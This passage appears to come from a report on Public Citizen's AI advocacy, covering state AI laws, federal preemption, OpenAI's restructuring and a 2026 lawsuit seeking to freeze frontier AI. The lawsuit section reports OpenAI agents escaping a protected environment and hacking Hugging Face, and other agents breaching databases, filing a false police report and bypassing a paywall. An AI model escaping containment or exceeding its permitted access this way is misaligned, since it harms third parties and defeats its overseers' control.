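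One reason may be that technology companies also draft bills. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found chatbot bills in several states with similarly worded exemptions for industry, and Google publicly backed the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that companies were trying to write safety rules that would exempt some of their main products.

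The health insurance model, titled *Model State Law Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Coverage Decisions*, requires companies that use AI to decide whether to pay for care to make sure the software takes account of the patient's own medical history. Arizona, California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas had enacted laws on AI in coverage decisions by October 2025, according to Public Citizen's health coverage tracker. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists seven more, including a Colorado law that bars insurers from denying care as medically unnecessary on an AI's output alone. The model's opening provisions closely follow California's law, which dates from 2024. Neither of Public Citizen's trackers identifies a state that adopted the model's text.

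### The fight over preemption

Federal preemption could undo all of these state laws at once. In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws to a tax and budget bill. Public Citizen called it "a Big Tech immunity bill of epic proportions". The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

Public Citizen was one of many opponents of the plan. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that officials in all 50 states had criticized it, including some Republican attorneys general. The margin was so wide that it is hard to credit any single group with the result.

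That November, White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Public Citizen responded on November 21 with Claypool's *Robo-Trump*, a report on the industry's political spending. In the press release, Public Citizen put the total at more than $1.1 billion and said this money "fueled" the attack on state laws.

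Branch used a narrower figure from the report when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on December 10. He said large technology and electronics companies had spent over $764.5 million on politics in 2024 and 2025, with more than 75% going to Republicans and 46% coming from Elon Musk. The spending shows that the industry had access to power, but not what it got in return. Musk's share makes the figure much weaker as evidence about preemption, because most of his money went into the 2024 election, before the moratorium existed, and he had many other reasons to want Trump to win.

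Branch's testimony described the moratorium, the defense bill and a leaked draft executive order as successive attempts to block state AI laws, each with less public debate than the last. He also cited a Gallup poll in which 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules. That result doesn't show support for state laws in particular, because people who want rules may prefer that Congress write them.

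Republicans had dropped preemption from the defense bill by then, but Trump signed the executive order the day after Branch testified. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some states' federal broadband money at risk. It could not repeal a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC has made that argument against each federal attempt at preemption since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

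### The argument over a patchwork

Supporters of preemption say that companies can't sensibly follow different rules in each state. This argument has some merit. Gluck and Fryc, who track chatbot bills for the Future of Privacy Forum, found that states define "chatbot" so differently that similar products may face different requirements. Deepfake laws also vary. A labeled deepfake that is legal in most states is illegal in Texas during the last 30 days of a campaign, and Colorado requires the name of the AI tool in the file's metadata. Large companies can pay lawyers to work through these differences, but a startup may struggle.

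Public Citizen replied in *Congress Must Reject Deregulation and Pass Enforceable Federal Protections* (2025) that the industry was thriving under state laws, since investors valued OpenAI at over $500 billion and Anthropic at $183 billion. This isn't a very good answer, because those valuations are little evidence of how small companies were doing, and many of the state laws were too new to have had much effect.

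Public Citizen's better argument is that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones, so preemption would have left people with almost no protection. The group wants a federal "floor" of minimum standards that states can exceed. This would guarantee some protection everywhere, but companies would still face different rules in states that went further. The main disagreement is over whether letting states respond to new problems faster than Congress does justifies those differences.

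### The bills in Congress in late 2026

Federal proposals to preempt state AI laws came back several times in 2026. The White House released a legislative framework that Weissman called "a hollow document" whose only binding provision was preemption. In June, a draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft in September would have let the government block unsafe models but would also have overridden state laws.

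On September 16, Public Citizen set out its conditions in a joint letter to Senate leaders, published by the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The signers wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, independent auditors to check the models, and states to keep the power to go further. They also warned of "plausibly existential risks to humanity", the kind of threat Public Citizen had set aside as speculative in 2023.

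The June and September drafts both fail the condition on state laws. Trahan's later FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), so it fails the first condition. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, comes closer to what the signers asked for.

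AI is still a small part of Public Citizen's lobbying of Congress. Congress.wiki, which summarizes federal lobbying disclosures, lists congressional stock trading, Supreme Court ethics, drug prices and patents among the group's issues. The AI entries relate to defense and budget bills, the same kinds of bills that Republicans tried to use to preempt state AI laws. Federal disclosures do not cover lobbying in state capitals, where Public Citizen has done much of its AI work.

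### The letters about Grok

In August 2025, Public Citizen and other advocacy groups asked the White House Office of Management and Budget to bar federal agencies from using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The month before, Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. The groups wrote again in October, and on November 21 Public Citizen said that Grok's antisemitic and white nationalist rhetoric should disqualify it from government use. The groups sent a third letter in February 2026, after X users had used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children.

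The government expanded its use of Grok anyway. In September 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, agreed to offer them Grok for 42 cents each. In January 2026, while the scandal over the images was still in the news, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would run on Pentagon networks. The signers of the February letter complained that the budget office still had not told agencies to stop using it. Public Citizen had less leverage here than it had with the FEC, because an agency has to answer a rulemaking petition but can ignore a letter.

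## Legal action over OpenAI's restructuring and frontier AI

Nader and the lawyer Alan Morrison founded Public Citizen's law firm, the Litigation Group, in 1972. Most of its cases are against federal agencies, often to get documents released or to make an agency issue an overdue regulation. In 2002, for example, it persuaded an appeals court to order the federal workplace safety agency to finish a long-delayed rule on hexavalent chromium, a carcinogen found in factories. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) appears alongside a list of the organization's areas of legal expertise: administrative law, constitutional law and government transparency.

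The group is also known for its Supreme Court work. In 1976 it won a ruling that the First Amendment protects advertisements for drug prices. Companies have since used that ruling to fight regulations of their own speech. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Morrison persuaded the Court to strike down the legislative veto, which had let one house of Congress cancel an executive decision. Since 1990 the group has helped other lawyers prepare Supreme Court cases against better-funded opponents.

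The Litigation Group does not appear to have brought a major AI case of its own. It is a small firm and has been busy suing the Trump administration. On AI, Public Citizen first tried to get state attorneys general to act against OpenAI. When it went to court itself in November 2026, outside lawyers led the case.

### The letters about OpenAI

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that everyone benefits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. On paper, the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest investors. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, so it would receive most of the profits if AGI turned out to be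 worth trillions.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue if its directors sell its assets too cheaply, and its beneficiaries are the public. State law therefore makes the attorney general responsible for protecting those assets. California's attorney general had authority because OpenAI is based there, and Delaware's because OpenAI is incorporated there. An advocacy group generally can't sue over a charity it has no role in, so Public Citizen wrote letters to the two attorneys general.

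Public Citizen first wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in January 2024. Two months earlier, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had fired Altman as chief executive and reinstated him within days, under pressure from staff and investors. Weissman suspected that the for-profit subsidiary controlled the nonprofit. He asked Bonta to investigate and, if the nonprofit had abandoned its charitable purpose, to dissolve it and give its assets to an independent charity. Regulators had required a similar transfer in the 1990s, when Blue Cross of California became a for-profit company and had to put about $3 billion into two new foundations.

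In December 2024, OpenAI said it needed far more capital than its founders had imagined and that investors on that scale wanted ordinary shares without a cap. It proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public mission. The nonprofit would give up control but become one of the richest charities in history. This is a serious argument, because control of an AI company isn't worth much if the company can't afford computers, but it doesn't show that the charity was getting a fair price.

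Public Citizen kept writing to Bonta as the plan developed, and also wrote to Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. On September 11, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would also hold a stake worth more than $100 billion. Public Citizen objected in a letter the next day that the size of the stake did not fix the original problem, which was that the nonprofit had shown little sign of controlling the business.

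The attorneys general let the deal go ahead on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the company's $500 billion valuation. The foundation will get more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. It also appoints the company's directors, who must put the mission ahead of shareholders' returns on questions of safety and security. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

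Whether $130 billion was a fair price depends mostly on how likely OpenAI is to become enormously profitable. If it becomes an ordinary successful company, the foundation did well, because the old caps might never have applied. If AGI brings in trillions, investors will keep a large amount that would have gone to charity under the old caps, and the extra shares will make up only part of it.

Public Citizen did not get the independent charity it had asked for. The final terms were still much better for the nonprofit than the December 2024 plan, but the record doesn't show that Public Citizen's letters secured any of them. Many others had also pushed for changes, including a coalition of California foundations and Musk, who sued. Weissman remained unconvinced that the foundation would have real control.

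### The suit against five AI companies

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX Super Intelligence (Musk's AI business) in San Francisco Superior Court. The other plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The suit also names the OpenAI Foundation, the charity whose assets Public Citizen had wanted the attorneys general to protect.

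Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case on behalf of Public Citizen, Inc., the lobbying corporation, rather than the Foundation. He had already sued OpenAI on behalf of a woman who says ChatGPT harmed her mental health (NJBIZ, *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Another lawyer on the case, Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had helped organize a separate campaign against OpenAI's restructuring.

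Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a protected environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's platform. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself. The plaintiffs say OpenAI took days to notice. They also describe agents that tried to hack a university library, got into an Australian government health database, sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

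The July incident is well documented. According to *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged it, and Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents hacked, published its own findings. But the news stories the plaintiffs cite for these opening examples are all about OpenAI or Anthropic, so a judge could easily ask why the same order should cover Google, Meta and SpaceX.

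### The executives' warnings

The plaintiffs rely heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about AI:

- Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world."
- Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%.
- Musk has compared developing AI to "summoning the demon."
- Google DeepMind published a paper which warned that AGI could arrive by 2030 and cause harms severe enough to destroy humanity.
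- Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, acknowledged concerns about keeping humans in control of superintelligence.
- Anthropic told investors two days before the suit that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

These statements are useful to the plaintiffs because a company can't easily claim ignorance of a danger that its chief executive has discussed in public. They are much weaker as evidence of how likely the danger is. Altman's remark sounds like a dark joke, since he added that there would be great companies in the meantime. Amodei was giving a personal estimate for AI in general, not any Anthropic model. The statement to investors is more formal, but lawyers write such warnings to cover every possible risk so that shareholders can't complain later.

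Hetzscholdt, who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a related criticism. He thinks the plaintiffs have good evidence that developers don't fully understand their models, but wrongly treat it as proof that developers can't control them. People use aircraft and medicines even though they can't predict everything about them. The comparison is limited, though, because regulators test both before the public can use them, and the July incident was a failure of control as well as of understanding.

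### Which law the companies may have broken

California's Unfair Competition Law lets courts stop business practices that are unlawful or unfair. An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can take a violation of almost any statute and use it as the basis for a case. The plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

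1. recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems
2. developing AGI or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Only the fourth clearly resembles something already illegal. California and federal law both ban unauthorized access to computers, but generally only when the person acts knowingly or intentionally. OpenAI will presumably say it never meant its agents to attack Hugging Face. No statute prohibits building AGI. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't limit their models' capabilities.

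The plaintiffs rely on public nuisance, a much older and broader idea. California's civil code defines a nuisance as anything that injures health or interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property, and a public nuisance as one that affects a whole community. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems, which closely follows that definition. Because the definition is in a statute, the plaintiffs can argue that creating a nuisance is "unlawful" even where no AI law applies.

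Courts have recently accepted nuisance claims about very different products. *'Plastics Recycling Fraud' and the Continued Expansion of Public Nuisance Claims* (2025), by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that defends companies, described one such ruling as a significant development. The Sierra Club and other nonprofits had sued Exxon Mobil for making and promoting single-use plastics that it allegedly knew would pollute California. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part, Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let the nuisance claim continue. The judge compared it to earlier cases against opioid and gun companies and rejected Exxon's argument that a manufacturer is liable only for promoting a product for a dangerous use.

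The AI plaintiffs have an easier case than the Sierra Club in one respect. Plastic becomes pollution only after many other people have handled it, whereas the July attack came directly from OpenAI's own agents. This advantage doesn't extend to bioweapons, because a criminal would have to misuse the model. California courts have been less willing to blame manufacturers when someone else misuses their product, and a state appeals court rejected nuisance claims against gun makers in 2005 for lack of evidence on causation.

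The Exxon ruling also offers the AI plaintiffs limited support. The judge dismissed the groups' claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which the AI plaintiffs are also using, and gave the groups 30 days to fix it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Must Defend Sierra Club's California Nuisance Lawsuit* (2025). At that stage, he had to assume that all their allegations were true. A state judge in San Francisco doesn't have to follow a federal trial court on California law.

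The plaintiffs could also argue that the practices are *unfair*, which doesn't require showing that they violate another law. California courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the plaintiff is not a competitor. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness, and others require a close connection to a policy already in the law. The first test would suit the plaintiffs better, but the judge would have to weigh a disputed risk of human extinction against the potential benefits of AI.

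### Whether the groups can sue

Until 2004, anyone in California could sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and some lawyers used it to extract settlements from small businesses that had harmed nobody. Voters then passed Proposition 64, which requires a private plaintiff to have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice, so fear of what AI might do is not enough. Swenson reported that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threats from each company's models.

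They rely on a rule from the California Supreme Court's decision in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna, a health insurer, had threatened to drop doctors who sent patients outside its network. The association's staff spent at least 200 hours advising doctors and responding to the policy. The court unanimously held that this staff time could count as lost money or property, because the association pays its staff and could have used their time for something else. The organization has to be protecting a genuine mission that it already had, and money spent on the lawsuit itself doesn't count.

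It is doubtful that this fits Public Citizen well. The group has worked on AI since 2023, much as it does on dozens of other subjects, so the companies can argue that this is its normal work rather than a diversion from it. The medical association was also responding to one insurer's policy that directly affected its members, while Public Citizen would have to show that it spent money because of what each of five companies did. Staff time spent on the 2026 hacking incidents would be better evidence than another report on AI policy.

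The Irreplaceable Education Fund may have a stronger claim, and one plaintiff with a good claim may be enough for the case to continue. The fund shifted resources from other work to address AI risks, according to EconoTimes' account of the complaint in *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). A judge will want to know what the other work was and how much it cost.

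The choice of a state court helps here because California's courts aren't bound by a 2024 US Supreme Court ruling that an organization can't sue in federal court just because it spent money to oppose something. A federal judge in Hawaii dismissed a similar case against OpenAI in September 2025. The plaintiff, an AI safety advocate, wanted to keep the company's products out of the state until it added safety measures, but the judge found that the advocate lacked standing to ask for that, according to Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

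State officials can sue without having to show that anyone lost money. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under a law that lets the state act in the public interest. California's Unfair Competition Law gives Attorney General Rob Bonta a similar power, so he could bring much the same case.

### Whether a court can halt AI research

The plaintiffs want one order to stop the five companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best as of November 12, 2026, and another to stop them from letting AI systems conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The Unfair Competition Law lets a judge block what a company "proposes" to do as well as what it has already done, so the plaintiffs don't have to wait for a catastrophe. But judges normally use that power against specific practices, such as a misleading advertisement or an illegal fee, and these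 orders would stop the main business of an industry.

California judges can refuse to apply the law when a case would make them set complex economic policy or do a regulator's job. The companies will probably ask the court to do so here. They can point out that California has already passed a frontier AI law and that Congress, which the Democrats had just won back, was considering more legislation. They may also argue that publishing research and writing software are forms of speech. The plaintiffs can reply that neither legislature has given anyone the power to stop a dangerous model, and that courts have always been able to stop a nuisance without a statute.

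The first order also has a practical problem. A judge would have to decide when one model is "more capable" than another, and a new model might be better at programming but no better at biology. The companies would have to know before a training run whether it would break the order. The ban on AI-run research is easier to define, but AI already does so much of the programming at these companies that it would be hard to say when a person is still directing the work.

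Other plaintiffs have asked for less. Florida wants a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight states that sued it in October want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they share human values, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Both requests would leave OpenAI a way to continue development, which makes them easier for a judge to grant than an open-ended ban. Such a ban has some of the same weakness as Public Citizen's 2023 call for a pause.

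One argument for suing all five companies together is that none of them wants to stop alone. Antitrust law may also prevent them from agreeing to stop together. In September 2026, a different group of plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown that harmed paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court order would avoid that problem, because complying with one isn't a conspiracy. But it would not bind Chinese developers or American companies outside the case, and the Trump administration has resisted strict rules largely because it fears losing to China.

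### The companies' response

By November 13, none of the companies had filed a response and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny. Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters. OpenAI had already answered a similar demand from Florida. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that it wanted policies covering the whole industry rather than one company. OpenAI could argue that this voluntary pause makes an order unnecessary, though the plaintiffs could also cite it as evidence that a pause is possible.

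OpenAI and Anthropic can also cite the White House accord they signed on September 29. It asks developers to commission outside safety checks, but EconoTimes reported that it has no deadline or penalties.

Lawyers were skeptical of this kind of case even before Public Citizen filed it, as Law360 reported in "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say". Hetzscholdt found the evidence of safety problems persuasive but thought the order would be considerably harder to win. That seems right, because a judge who took the July attack seriously could order better containment of agents or outside testing without freezing anything, and such an order would be easier to defend on appeal.

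The companies will probably first file a demurrer, in which a defendant argues that a case has no legal basis even if all the facts it alleges are true. They might also invoke California's law against suits that punish speech, but Exxon failed with that argument in the plastics case because the law exempts certain suits brought in the public interest. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.
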